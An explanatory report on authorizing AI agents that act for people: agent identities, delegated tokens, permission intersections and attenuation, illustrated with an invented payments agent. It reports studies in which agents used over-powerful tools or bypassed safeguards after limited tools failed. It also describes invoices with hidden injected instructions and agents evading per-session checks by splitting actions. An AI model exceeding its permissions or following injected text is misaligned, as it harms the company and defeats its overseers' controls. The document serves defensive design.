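Giving an agent a person's password makes the two indistinguishable in every log, as in Maria's case. A user can also hand over a password in the middle of a task. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent's tools ask the user for information, and NIST notes that someone could use this feature to collect passwords, although the protocol warns against it.

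Long-lived API keys also make it hard to tell who acted. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with each request, much like a password. Developers like these keys because they are quick to set up but, as with a bearer token, anyone who has a copy can use one. A payment made with a key could have come from the agent, a test program or a former contractor. The longer a key stays valid, the more time it has to leak.

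NIST also warns against running agents under local user accounts. A developer who installs an agent on her laptop often runs it under her own account. The agent can then reach everything her account can, and its commands appear under her name. The company may not know the agent exists, because agents installed this way are hard to track in a central register.

It is uncertain how common all this is. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by Gravitee, a software company, in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as principals in their own right and another 45.6% used shared API keys. A vendor's survey is weak evidence for exact percentages, but the result fits what NIST heard from the public and from companies working on agents.

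The main remedy is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to tie these to the user or system that operates it. NIST recommends several existing technologies for this, including SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which gives a running program an identity without anyone having to store a password for it. Otsuka and colleagues explain that before issuing an identity document, the software checks properties of the requesting program, such as the account it runs under and a fingerprint of the package it came from. Another program on the same machine can't get the agent's document just by requesting it, because its properties don't match.

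Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen credential is useful, and proof of possession makes it harder to use at all. With a method called DPoP, the authorisation server ties the token to a private key held by the agent, and the agent signs every request with that key. A thief who copies the token from a log file can't use it without the key. This helps with attribution, because a request with the agent's token almost certainly came from something that held the agent's key.

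These remedies depend on keeping the agent separate from the person. If an agent runs under Maria's account on her laptop, it may be able to use her private key as well as her token, which would make its signature indistinguishable from hers. For local agents, NIST therefore suggests a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the agent can access.

SPIFFE works because the company controls the machines and can check what runs on them. As South explains, a supplier or bank that receives a request from the agent can't see those machines, so it can't make the same checks.

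### Registering agents and the people behind them

Large identity platforms now treat agents as a separate kind of principal. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, an administrator first creates a blueprint, a parent definition from which the company makes individual agent identities. Microsoft defines three roles for the people connected to an agent. Owners handle its setup and credentials. Managers are responsible for it within the company's hierarchy and can request access for it. Sponsors are accountable for its purpose and decide whether the company should keep it, and every agent identity needs at least one.

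For Maria's department, the agent's owner might be an IT engineer and its sponsor the head of accounts payable. If Maria asks for a payment, she is the user, not either of them, and the log entry for that payment should name her. The sponsor is the person to call if the agent should not be making payments at all.

Registering agents doesn't guarantee that logs will identify them. Microsoft's audit logs did not distinguish agents from other identities by default, according to its June 2026 documentation. Actions by an agent identity appeared as those of a service principal, Microsoft's term for an application's identity. Some agents also have user accounts, so that they can work with services designed for people, and their actions appeared as those of users. An administrator could tell the difference by looking up the identity's number in another system. The separate sign-in log had an "Is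 Agent" filter that picked out agents directly.

Google's version gives each agent a SPIFFE-based identity and a certificate that lasts 24 hours. Google Cloud ties the agent's access tokens to that certificate, so a stolen token doesn't work elsewhere. When an agent acts for a user, the logs contain both identities, as in the delegated payment above. Unlike an ordinary service account, the agent's identity can't be impersonated, and by default programs can't share it.

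### What the identity is attached to

Otsuka and colleagues object that all of these methods authenticate a token, a certificate or a running program, but not the model, the instructions that govern it or the intent behind its next action. An agent may identify itself correctly, read an invoice with hidden instructions a minute later and send the money to a thief. Its credentials remain valid throughout, and nothing in the identity system detects the change.

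They also separate four things that people call an agent's identity:

| Kind | What it identifies | Typical evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model | A fingerprint of its parameters | Until retraining |
| Agent | A model with particular instructions and tools | A fingerprint of the instructions | A session or task |
| Workload | One running copy of the program | A SPIFFE document | Usually short |
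| Delegated | Authority received from a person or organisation | A token with an "act" field | As long as the grant |

The objection is right that no credential can establish intent, but a company can identify the model and the instructions, at least in part.

Lampson and colleagues already did this for ordinary programs. Their system could compute a short fingerprint of a program before loading it. If the company had certified that fingerprint, the program ran under a trusted identity. Otherwise, it ran as "unknown" and could open only files that explicitly allowed unknown programs. A more recent framework described by Otsuka and colleagues puts a fingerprint of the model's parameters and software version in the agent's identity document, so any change to the model invalidates the identity.

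Google takes nearly the opposite approach, tying an agent's identity to the numbered resource that hosts it in Google's cloud. If a company deletes an agent and installs an exact copy, Google Cloud gives the copy a new identity, and an administrator has to grant its permissions again. By the same logic, an agent that stays in place would keep its identity and permissions even if someone rewrote its instructions.

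Suppose the instructions for Maria's agent include the line "Do not pay a supplier whose bank details changed this week." On Monday, an engineer deletes the line while tidying up. On Tuesday, the agent pays the $8,400 to the new account. If the agent's identity depends only on its host, the log contains the same "ap-agent" before and after the edit, and by the time an investigator tests the agent a month later, its instructions may have changed again.

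If an agent's identity changed with every edit, correcting a spelling mistake would cancel its permissions and stop that night's payments. The log would also list dozens of apparently unrelated agents over a year, and somebody would have to work out that they were all the same one.

The 1992 system offers a sensible compromise by separating a program's name from its fingerprint. The name stays the same across versions, and the company certifies which fingerprints may use it. For the payments agent, the permissions would belong to the name "ap-agent". A change to the model, the instructions or the list of tools would produce a new fingerprint, and the new version couldn't make payments until someone had reviewed it. Each log entry would contain both the name and the fingerprint, so the investigator could find the exact instructions in force on Tuesday and see that a line was missing.

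This works less well for agents than for the programs of 1992. Lampson and colleagues treated a program's name as standing for a specification that every certified version obeys. Nobody can guarantee that for a language model, which may respond differently to the same input. Certifying a version of an agent means only that the company has tested it and accepts the result. A company that rents its model from another firm usually can't fingerprint the parameters and must trust the provider's version name. A fingerprint of the instructions also doesn't cover text that reaches the agent later through prompt injection.

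### Shared agents, scheduled agents and departed owners

Several people in an office sometimes instruct the same agent. Suppose the department adds its agent to a group chat. Maria asks it to pay an invoice, her colleague Priya corrects the amount, and Tom tells it to wait until Friday. The "sub" field can name only one of them. South reports that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by people with different permissions.

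The company could enter "accounts payable team" as the user, but this would recreate the problem of six people sharing one login. It is better to issue a token for each action in the name of the person whose instruction led to it. The log would then attribute the new amount to Priya and the payment to Maria. Where the company wants two people to authorise an action, the joint principal A ∧ B is the right model, because both people have to make the request themselves and the agent can't combine two loosely related messages into one approval.

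Groups cause a similar difficulty when they act as sponsors. Microsoft's system lets a group sponsor an agent, and all the group's direct members then have sponsor rights over it. This helps when someone is on holiday, but each member can easily assume that another is watching the agent, so a company would do well to name one person as well as the group.

It is unclear what it means for a scheduled agent to act for someone who isn't there. In March, Maria sets up a job that pays due invoices at 2 a.m. every day. When the job runs, she has logged out and the agent's authority has expired under the 30-minute rule. Lampson and colleagues proposed a permanently available service that would renew a user's delegations in her absence, but they had not worked out the details.

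The token standard allows for such cases with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that software can exchange for new access tokens when the user is away. The log entry at 2:00 would then contain "user=maria, actor=ap-agent", as if Maria had just asked for the payment. Alternatively, the agent can act on its own behalf, which Jones and colleagues class as neither impersonation nor delegation. The log entry would then accurately show who was active at 2:00 but omit Maria.

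Either way, the log should identify the schedule, the person who created it and anyone who has changed it since, in addition to the two fields in the basic token. An investigator could then tell a request Maria made this morning from a standing instruction she gave in March and may have forgotten.

In June, Maria resigns. If the agent uses her credentials, closing her account stops the nightly payments. The easiest fix is to leave the account open, but then the log records new payments under the name of someone who no longer works there. If the agent uses an API key that she created, the payments continue, but she may have kept a copy of the key. If the agent has its own identity, the company can close her account, cancel the permissions she delegated and have someone else set up the schedule again.

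The departure of a sponsor is harder to notice, because the agent goes on working. Microsoft describes the transfer of sponsorship to the sponsor's manager as automatic, but another Microsoft page lists the transfer among the tasks an administrator can add to a workflow for departing staff. A company should therefore test what its own system does. It should also make sure that the new sponsor knows. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without such workflows the transfer happens silently. A manager could become the sponsor of an agent that pays suppliers every night without ever having heard of it. (Whether she would be legally responsible for its payments is a separate matter.)

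Deleting an unwanted agent may leave parts of it behind. In Microsoft's system, the agent's user account remains, though it can no longer log in. In Google's, the old permissions stay in the company's policies as inactive entries until an administrator removes them. South recommends removing a retired agent's identity from every connected system, because cancelling only its current credentials can leave its registration and trust relationships in place for an attacker to use later.

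## How much of the user's authority an agent should have

When a payment request names both Maria and the agent, the payment system still needs a rule for whose permissions apply. Maria can pay invoices of up to $10,000, and the agent's account can pay up to $250,000. The company could let the agent do everything Maria may do, or give the agent a role of its own. More strictly, it could allow only the actions that Maria's permissions, the agent's permissions and the task all cover.

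### Inheriting the user's permissions

If the agent inherits all of Maria's permissions, the company doesn't have to write new rules. When her limit goes up, so does the agent's. It also can't do anything for her that she couldn't do herself, which removes much of the danger of a confused deputy. An agent with only the employee's permissions could not have deleted the firewall logs for him.

Maria's permissions cover far more than any one request needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes roles as a compromise that companies made for people because they couldn't set permissions afresh for every task. Roles also tend to grow, and NIST lists this "entitlements creep" among the reasons they stay too broad. For example, Maria may still be able to read salary files because she used to work in human resources.

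The compromise works fairly well for people because they leave many of their permissions unused. Maria could open all 4,000 supplier records, but it would take her weeks, and a colleague would probably ask what she was doing. An agent looking for a missing phone number might open all 4,000 in a few minutes and then try to open the salary files.

Agents use more authority than they need, at least in simulations. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 invented tasks with six tools each. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had needlessly broad access or bypassed a safeguard. In one task, the agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. Six of the eleven models used an over-powerful tool in more than 30% of cases before they had tried all the more limited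 ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

When GPT-5.2 chose an over-powerful tool, it was usually after more limited tools had failed. It did so at once in 5 cases, in 13 more after one limited tool had failed, and in another 35 after two had failed. These were temporary faults, such as a lost connection, so the agent could have tried again. No attacker was involved. *FORTIS* (2026), another test of agents under ordinary conditions, also found that models treated a missing optional feature as permission to use a more powerful tool.

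Agents may choose powerful tools unnecessarily because they don't know which tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) by adding a short label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels cut premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, whereas irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. But on most models, the labels mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the agent had tried the limited tools once. Adding an instruction to prefer limited tools helped more. In the best case, the share of tasks that the agent completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

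Labels and instructions are a weak basis for letting an agent inherit all of the user's authority. Even in the best case above, the agent completed only slightly more than half the tasks without a powerful tool. However, a limited tool was always enough for the tasks in both studies. A real agent can't know that in advance, and newer models may choose better.

### A role for the agent

Alternatively, the company can treat the agent like a new employee and give it the permissions its job requires, whoever is asking. *Lost in Permissions* (2026) explains that Microsoft 365 offers applications both arrangements. With delegated permissions, an application acts for a signed-in user and can access only what that user can. With application permissions, it needs no signed-in user and may have access to mailboxes, files or chats across the whole organisation.

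Having its own role suits an agent that works at night, when no user is present. It also lets the agent do some useful work that it couldn't do if it inherited the user's permissions. Suppose the company keeps a list of bank accounts under investigation for fraud, and clerks aren't allowed to read it because a suspect might find out about the investigation. An agent with access to the list could check Maria's supplier and tell her only whether the payment can go ahead.

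The danger is that anyone who can give the agent instructions gains the authority of its role. A clerk, for instance, can use the payments agent's $250,000 limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) points out that a company may connect an agent to tools that a particular user isn't entitled to use. A check on the agent's role alone misses this problem. Users also ask agents for things they are allowed to do themselves but that the company doesn't want any agent to do, and a check on the user's permissions alone misses those requests.

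### Only what user, agent and task all permit

The stricter rule applies both checks and adds the limits of the task:

P(user) ∩ P(agent) ∩ S(task)

The agent may take an action only if it belongs to P(user), the set of actions the user may take; P(agent), the set the company lets the agent take for anyone; and S(task), the scope of this particular delegation. The agent's authority is the intersection of the three sets, written P(user) ∩ P(agent) ∩ S(task).

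Maria asks the agent to pay invoice 5531, for $8,400. The task covers reading the invoice and the supplier's record, and making that one payment to the account on file.

| Action | P(Maria) | P(agent) | S(task) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 5531 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Read this supplier's record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Pay $8,400 for invoice 5531 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
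| Pay $84,000 for invoice 5531 | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Pay next month's $3,000 invoice | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Put new bank details into effect alone | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Approve a trainee's expenses | Yes | No | No | Refuse |

The intersection contains the first three actions and nothing else. For the amount, the calculation comes down to the smallest of the three limits:

min($10,000, $250,000, $8,400) = $8,400

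If Maria asks for an $84,000 payment, the task and the agent's account both allow it, but her own $10,000 limit prevents it. If the finance director, whose limit is $500,000, asks for a $300,000 payment, the agent's $250,000 limit prevents it. Hidden text in the invoice can't redirect the money either, as long as the task specifies which account to pay. The formula doesn't establish whether Tom approved Monday's change to that account, so that has to be checked in the company's records.

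Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, has published a rule close to this one. When a user delegates to an agent, the agent's scope becomes

S(agent) = S(user) ⊓ S(role of the agent)

The operator ⊓ keeps only the resources, types of action and classes of data that both sides permit, and it keeps every prohibition from either side. The system then compares each request with a statement of the task, which the user's side fixes before the agent starts work. The statement can narrow the agent's scope but not widen it.

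#### How much the task limit adds

Noyan measured the effect of roles and task limits in an invented company with six departments. Each of fifteen permissions, such as reading a database or sending email to outsiders, was worth one to three points according to its risk. An agent with all fifteen had 31 points of exposure. On 100 test tasks, limiting the agent to its department's role removed 27.9% of this exposure. Adding a task limit, which a small language model predicted from the task description, raised the reduction to 84.4%.

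The 84.4% includes permissions the system removed by mistake. In 23 of the 100 tasks, the agent lost at least one permission it needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system ready for use should make this mistake in fewer than 10% of tasks while keeping its precision at 90% or above. No version met both conditions. Even so, the agent kept little access it didn't need, on average about half a point out of 4.85 per task.

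Muruaga also measured how often the agent completed its user's task in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging work. The full system, which includes several checks besides the intersection, lowered the completion rate by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. In a separate test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already been taken over. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded in at least 75% of cases without the defence, and none succeeded with it.

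A task limit can block legitimate work. If Maria's invoice includes $60 for delivery, for example, the correct payment is $8,460 and the limit blocks it. She can raise that limit herself because $8,460 is within her own authority. If the invoice were for $10,060, someone with a higher limit would have to make the request.

The fraud list is harder to handle because Maria can't read it, so under the strict rule her agent can't either. The company could let a small separate program check the list under its own authority and return only "pay" or "don't pay". This program needs broad access, as Hardy's compiler did, but it can have fixed behaviour and accept only an account number. Maria could still learn who is under investigation by entering one supplier after another, so the company would want to limit how many checks she can make.

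### Setting the limits of a task

A permission such as "make payments" is too broad to express S(task), but a Rich Authorization Request can be specific enough. For Maria's invoice, the agent's request to the authorisation server might contain this:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "actions": ["pay"],
  "invoice": "5531",
  "amount": "8400.00",
  "currency": "USD",
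  "payee_account": "ending 4471"
}]
```

Whoever runs the payment system decides which fields a payment request has. The server can then issue a token for this payment alone. But the format only describes the request, so the server still has to check it against Maria's permissions and the agent's. Muruaga adds that such a token doesn't reflect what the agent has already done. A token that allows the agent to read documents and send email doesn't prevent it from emailing a confidential document to an outsider.

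Somebody also has to decide what the task covers. Maria could fill in a form, but that might take her longer than paying the invoice herself. Some systems, such as MiniScope, which Zhou and Zhang describe, select permissions to cover the plan an agent proposes. This is convenient, but an agent that has read an invoice containing an attacker's instructions may propose a plan that follows them. Noyan's small model uses only the description of the task, before the agent starts reading anything. An attacker who can alter that description can still obtain too much authority, though never more than the other two sets in the formula allow.

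A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google offer for their online services. Xu calls a set of permissions minimal if it is enough for the task and no other sufficient set allows only part of what it allows. A task can have two minimal sets, each allowing something the other doesn't.

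An agent can read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, with either of two permissions. One allows 286 operations in 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. The other allows 565 operations in 27 services, all of them read-only. A company that mainly fears damage should choose the read-only permission, but one more worried about disclosure may prefer the permission that reaches fewer services.

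Xu found such ties in about 30% of the tasks for Microsoft's services and 3.2% of those for Google's. Microsoft grades its permissions from 1 to 4, but the grades often don't break the tie. In one case, a permission that covers 355 operations had the same grade as one that covers 11. Xu generated the tasks from the companies' own tables, so these percentages don't measure how often a working agent would encounter a tie. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission, so that a person at the company decides which risk to accept.

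### "Overlaying Governance"

The contents of a token stay fixed, so *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes storing each delegation as a relationship that the system re-evaluates at every request. The method, from a Huawei research centre in Germany, adds these relationships on top of a company's existing permission rules without rewriting the rules for people.

They distinguish six types of delegation:

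| Type | What the agent may do | Example for Maria's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Anything the user may do, as in impersonation | Use all of Maria's permissions |
| Scoped | Only certain actions or resources | Handle one supplier's invoices |
| Conditional | Act only while a condition holds | Work only inside the company network |
| Depth-bounded | Pass the authority on a limited number of times | Pass it to no other agent |
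| Temporal | Act only during a set period | Work until 5 p.m. |
| Group | Act only if several people authorise it | Proceed once Maria and Tom both agree |

A company can combine some of these, for example by limiting the agent to one supplier's invoices until 5 p.m. The basic design handles conditions and time limits directly. Depth limits need extra definitions, and group delegation needs a separate trusted check to confirm the approvals before the delegation takes effect.

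#### Bob and agent1

Ibrahim and Li define an agent's authorisation envelope as the resources it may use at a given moment and the conditions on that use. A resource is inside the envelope if a user who may access it has delegated authority to the agent, the delegation covers the resource, and the agent is active in the right part of the organisation. A "scope", in their terms, is a part of the organisation, such as a department or project, and is usually much broader than one task.

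In their example, a user called Bob wants agent1 to read a design document:

1. Bob has permission to view folder1, which contains the document. The folder belongs to the engineering scope, org/eng.
2. Bob delegates authority to agent1 for one hour.
3. The system opens a session for agent1 and places it in org/eng.
4. When agent1 tries to view the folder, the system works out two sets. One contains every agent with an active session in the folder's scope. The other contains every agent to which a permitted viewer of the folder has delegated authority.
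5. Agent1 is in both sets, so it may view the folder and the document.
6. After an hour the delegation expires and agent1 drops out of the second set, so it loses access. It would also lose access if someone removed its session from org/eng.

The automatic loss of access is useful because nobody has to find and cancel a token. But agent1 could also view any other engineering folder that Bob may view, because his delegation in this example limits the time and not the folders. The result is close to P(user) ∩ S(task) with a very broad S(task). The design has no direct counterpart to P(agent), although a company could get part of the effect by restricting where each agent may open sessions.

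#### What the proofs establish

Ibrahim and Li prove that their additions leave every person's existing permissions unchanged. They also prove that the system allows an agent to use a resource only if there is a human who may use it, a valid chain of delegation from that human to the agent, and an active session in a suitable scope. The agent loses access when no human meets these conditions.

The proofs depend on six assumptions about the rules. Agents and people must be separate kinds of principal, for instance, and every delegation must begin with a human whose permission the original rules recognise. The others mostly exclude name clashes, circular definitions and inconsistent inheritance between folders. In practice, the company also has to intercept every action by the agent and record the delegations correctly.

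The theorem requires an authorised human but, unlike the formula, doesn't require that this human made the request. Suppose Bob and a contractor both use agent1, and the contractor asks for the design document. The system finds Bob's permission and his delegation, so the theorem's conditions hold and agent1 may read the document. If agent1 then passes the contents to the contractor, it has acted as a confused deputy. A company could prevent this by giving each user a separate agent identity, or by including the requesting user in every check.

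#### The measured overhead

Ibrahim and Li tested the speed of their design on 13 synthetic sets of permissions, modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The largest had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 stored relationships. There, the median check time rose from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. Across all 13 sets, the median rose by at most 32%, and recording a new delegation typically took 4 to 10 milliseconds.

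The mean time for a check more than doubled in the largest cases, so a small number of checks were much slower than the rest. The comparison also slightly favored the baseline, which ran only checks, while the new design's runs mixed checks with updates. A few milliseconds hardly matter for a payment that would otherwise wait for a person or a bank.

### One agent on both sides of a control

Separation of duties fails in a way that none of these rules would catch by themselves. When one agent enters a supplier's new bank details for Maria and approves them for Tom, each step passes the formula:

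enter ∈ P(Maria) ∩ P(agent) ∩ S(Maria's task)

approve ∈ P(Tom) ∩ P(agent) ∩ S(Tom's task)

The theorem also holds, with Maria as the authorised human for one step and Tom for the other. But one forged letter claiming to be from a supplier could now divert every future payment.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) traces this control from accounting to AC-5 in NIST's catalogue. Jing cites Microsoft's advice to use several agents where compliance rules require duties to be divided, with an example from financial services in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. Jing also quotes an objection from an industry analysis that a person cannot approve her own request, but agents can, "by routing through each other".

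A simple candidate rule comes from *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on. Whoever publishes a version of a document must not be its author. For bank details, the approver would have to differ from whoever entered the change. Whether this helps depends on what the system compares. Maria and Tom are different users, so a comparison of users lets the change through. "The agent for Maria" and "the agent for Tom" are also different compound principals, in the terms of Lampson and colleagues. The system has to compare everyone involved in each step:

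{Maria, ap-agent} ∩ {Tom, ap-agent} = {ap-agent}

The result isn't empty, so the rule stops the approval.

The table compares this rule with four others. In the second case, Tom may enter changes and approve other people's, and the agent does both for him. In the third, two agents run on the same model with the same instructions.

| Rule | One agent, for Maria and Tom | One agent, both steps for Tom | Two similar agents, for Maria and Tom |
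|---|---|---|---|
| The two steps must have different users | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it |
| No agent may hold both permissions | Stops it | Stops it | Misses it |
| No agent may take both steps in one session | Misses it if the sessions differ | Stops it if the session is the same | Misses it |
| No person or agent may take part in both steps of one change | Stops it | Stops it | Misses it |
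| A person other than the one who requested the change must approve it directly | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |

Banning an agent from holding certain pairs of permissions, such as reading uploaded files and sending web requests, is easy to enforce but can block a lot of legitimate work. Noyan tested such a ban, removing one permission whenever a department's role contained both. In the three departments where this had any effect, it reduced weighted exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions. Noyan suggests blocking an agent only when it tries to use the second permission, but did not test this.

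Muruaga's system keeps a history of the types of action an agent has taken and refuses the next one if it would complete a forbidden pair. The company has to list these pairs in advance. In one test the full list stopped all data theft, but with one pair missing, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. The history also covers only one session, and Muruaga accepts that an agent can get around it by splitting the two actions between sessions. Maria's request and Tom's approval would normally be in different sessions. For bank details, it would be better to keep the history with the supplier's record, so that the system can check who took part in the change even if the approval comes much later.

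Using two agents, as in Microsoft's example, catches some errors, such as a digit that one of them miscopied. It is much weaker against a forged letter, because both agents may read it and make the same mistake or follow the same hidden instruction. Using different models would help a little, but giving the validating agent a different source of evidence, such as a bank's confirmation of the account holder's name, would help more.

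For changes that can divert money, the company should remove the power to approve from P(agent). Tom then can't delegate the approval to the agent and has to give it himself. He could still lose much of the benefit by approving a change based only on the agent's summary, because the agent that entered the account number would also have written his only evidence for it. He should instead check the change by calling the supplier on a phone number that was in the records beforehand.

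## Passing authority from one agent or system to the next

Maria's department might divide its work between two agents. She asks a general assistant to pay invoice 5531, the assistant hands the job to a payments agent, and the payments agent sends the instruction to the bank's API. South calls it recursive delegation when one agent passes part of its task and authority to another. The bank never deals with Maria directly, so it depends on what the agents pass along.

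### Three hops to the bank

Each time authority passes to another system, that system needs an identity (who asked and who is acting), a scope and a purpose, which here is to settle invoice 5531. The table shows what the next system should receive, and what the company loses if that system gets only a generic service credential.

| Hop | Identity | Scope | Purpose | Lost with a generic credential |
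|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria to assistant | Maria, logged in | Her own permissions, up to $10,000 | Pay invoice 5531 | Any way to apply Maria's limit and not a trainee's |
| Assistant to payments agent | Maria as user, assistant as actor | One payment of $8,400 to the account ending 4471 | Invoice 5531 | Every limit except the payments agent's own $250,000 |
| Payments agent to bank | The company as customer, the payments agent as actor, a reference that leads back to Maria | One transfer of $8,400 to that account | Invoice 5531 | Every limit except those on the company's bank account |

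Later systems can't recover information about a user's authority once an earlier hop has dropped it. If the assistant calls the payments agent through a service account, no later system can restore Maria's $10,000 limit. The assistant could add a sentence such as "Maria wants this paid", but Lampson and colleagues would call that only quoting, and hidden text in an invoice could make the assistant write the same sentence.

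The bank needs to know less about Maria than the payments agent does, because the bank's customer is the company. A transaction number is enough if the company can trace it to her. South points out that the records that help an auditor also let outsiders follow a person's activity from one company to the next, which is a good reason to leave her name out.

The purpose is probably the easiest of the three to lose, because an access token can work without it. One reader of NIST's August post observed that "every identity can be known and every individual authorization can be valid" while the company loses track of whether the work serves the original request.

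### A limit that can only shrink

Attenuation means that authority may shrink but never grow when someone passes it on. If Aₙ is the set of actions open to the nth holder, then

Aₙ₊₁ ⊆ Aₙ

For Maria's invoice, the limits might look like this:

| Holder | Most it may pay | For what | May pass the authority on | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | $10,000 per invoice | Any invoice in her work | Yes | She changes jobs |
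| Assistant | $8,400 | Invoice 5531 | Once | 9:30 |
| Payments agent | $8,400 | Invoice 5531, to the account ending 4471 | No | 9:20 |

The payments agent can pay $250,000 in other circumstances, but that figure does not apply here. Each expiry time must also be no later than the one before it, or the payments agent could keep acting after the assistant's authority had ended.

Checking each hop separately is not quite enough. Suppose the first payments agent is slow to answer, so the assistant passes the same task to a second one. Each agent's $8,400 limit is no higher than the assistant's, but together they can pay $16,800. Surapani and colleagues observe that delegation among agents can branch and merge, so a company should expect such cases. It needs either a rule that the branches' limits add up to no more than the original limit, or one shared record that closes after the first payment,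 as in EBL-Core.

A limit on the number of hops keeps the payments agent from enlisting an agent that nobody at the company knows about. Sending the instruction to the bank doesn't count as a hop, because it uses the authority rather than passing it on. The limit would also prevent the payments agent from using a specialised currency agent for an invoice in euros. The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, RFC 8693, has no field for such a limit, so a company has to add its own.

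South describes two ways to enforce attenuation. In the first, an agent asks the company's authorisation server for a narrower token each time it passes work on. This keeps the company's rules in one place, but every handoff has to wait for the server. RFC 8693 also leaves the new token's scope to the server's policy, so the authority narrows only if someone has configured the server to narrow it.

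In the second, the holder of a token narrows it without contacting anyone. Two token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, allow this. A Macaroon contains a list of conditions and a code computed from them with HMAC, a function that mixes a key with a text and is infeasible to reverse:

s₀ = HMAC(K, token number)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most $10,000")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "invoice 5531 only, at most $8,400")

Only the payment system has the key K. The assistant holds s₁, adds the condition about the invoice, computes s₂, and passes the conditions and s₂, but not s₁, to the payments agent. The payments agent can't remove the last condition, because the shorter list would need s₁, which can't be computed from s₂. It could add a condition, such as "at most $50,000", but the payment system checks all the conditions, so the limit stays at $8,400. To check the token, the payment system starts from K, repeats the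 calculation and compares the result with the value it received.

### What a chain of "act" fields records

A token that names both user and agent can also list earlier agents, by nesting one "act" field inside another. After the assistant has handed over the job, the payments agent's token might contain this:

```json
{
  "sub": "maria@company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
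  "act": {
    "sub": "ap-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor, ap-agent, is making the current request, and the inner actor acted before it. In a longer chain, the first actor is the most deeply nested.

An investigator can use the whole chain, but the payment system may not use it to decide on access. RFC 8693 requires the system that receives a token to consider only the top-level fields and the current actor, and classes earlier actors as "informational only". Suppose the security team suspends the assistant at 9:10 because someone has tampered with it. At 9:14 a token arrives with ap-agent as the current actor and the assistant nested inside. Under the standard, the payment system should not refuse the payment because of the assistant's suspension. The company has to make the authorisation server reject the assistant before it can pass anything on, or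 put the relevant fact in a top-level field.

The nested fields also don't record how much authority each agent had, and the agents don't sign them, so the payment system has to trust the server that wrote the list. South wants the last system in a chain to be able to verify every step back to the user cryptographically. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations, which they called the central gap in accountability.

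### Cancelling a task that has already started

If Maria realises that invoice 5531 is a duplicate and cancels the task, the payments agent's five-minute token still works until it expires, because the payment system checks the token's signature without contacting the server that issued it. Offline tokens make this worse because the issuer may not know which agents hold narrowed copies. South finds no clear, immediate way to send a cancellation down the chain of agents.

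The payment system could check every token with the authorisation server just before paying. The result is up to date, but payments stop whenever the server is down. Alternatively, the server can send out a notice. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets systems notify each other of security events almost immediately. Its Provider Commands let a company's login service send an application a signed order, such as "Unauthorize", to end a user's session. Both work only if every system in the chain receives the messages and acts on them.

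Because cancellation may arrive late, South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential as well as how long it lasts. An agent that makes two payments a second could make 600 in five minutes. If its token covers only one payment, it can make only one, no matter how late the cancellation arrives.

Cancelling the authority doesn't undo actions already taken. If Maria stops a run of 40 invoices after the agent has paid 12, the other 28 won't be paid, but somebody has to decide whether to ask the bank to return the first 12 payments. If the assistant marked all 40 invoices as paid at the start, somebody also has to correct the company's books, because 28 suppliers are still waiting for money recorded as sent.

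### Transaction tokens

Once a payment request enters the company's payment system, it may pass through several internal services, such as a fraud check and a ledger. If each service calls the next with its own credential, Maria disappears from the request. If they all forward her original access token, each of them holds a token that it could use for something else. Transaction tokens, an IETF draft, are meant to solve both problems:

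1. The payments agent's request arrives at the company's gateway with an access token.
2. The gateway sends that token to a transaction token service, along with the details of the payment.
3. The service checks them and returns a signed token that lasts a few minutes at most. It contains the user, the scope, a transaction number and the details that must not change, such as the amount and the account.
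4. The gateway passes this token to the fraud check, which passes it to the ledger, and each service verifies it before acting.

If an attacker controls the fraud check and changes the amount to $84,000, the ledger can compare that figure with the $8,400 in the signed token and reject the request.

The token works only within one trust domain, meaning a group of systems under a single authority, so it can't be used outside the bank. Services still have to authenticate each other separately, because the token isn't a login. In August 2026, NIST described the specification as one of several ongoing efforts to find ways to pass authority along chains of people and agents while ensuring that it narrows along the way.

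### The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant

Maria's assistant may need a supplier contract from an online service that another firm runs for her company. Ordinarily she would approve the connection on a consent screen, and the IT department might never hear of it. With dozens of staff and services, nobody would have a full list of which agents can read what. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant moves that decision to the company. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens.)

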